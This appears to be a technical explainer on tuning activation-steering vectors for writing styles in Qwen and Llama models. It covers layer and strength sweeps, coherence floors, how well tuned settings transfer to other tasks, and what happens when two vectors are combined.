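Layer 16 at a strength of 5 has the highest style score, but its coherence is far below the floor. Among the settings that pass, layer 20 at a strength of 4 has the highest style score, so the fine sweep would search around it. If scores change evenly between whole-number strengths, the sweep would find a best style score of about 73 at a strength of 4.1. Layer 16 would reach about 75 at a strength of 3.3, but the sweep would not include that setting. When two layers are this close, it is worth running the fine sweep at both.

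An average over five answers can also hide a failure. If four answers have a coherence of 90 and one has a coherence of 15, the average is exactly 75, so the setting would pass even though one answer in five was incoherent. The operator could also limit how many answers may fall below the floor. Trying many settings on the same five questions also favours settings that score well by chance, which is one reason for the final test on new prompts.

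That test matters because some of the chosen settings failed even on the same kind of short question used for tuning. Some produced incoherent text, which was more common in Qwen, and others produced hardly any of the style, which was more common in Llama. Bullet points and a formal tone were among the ten easiest styles to produce in both models, and rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten hardest.

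When Subbiah and colleagues used the tuned settings for summaries and emails, many styles became weaker. Second-person writing and headings carried over poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Part of the difference may come from the ratings, because a different model scored the summaries and emails on a different scale.

An operator who wants two behaviours at once should repeat the search for a layer and strength with both vectors in place. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two separately tuned vectors to Qwen, average coherence was between 37 and 48, depending on how they combined them. Coherence rose to 97 when they scaled both vectors to length 1, averaged them and added the result at layer 16 with a fixed strength, but the average style score was only 36. At layer 20, with a higher strength, coherence was 76 and the style score was 56.
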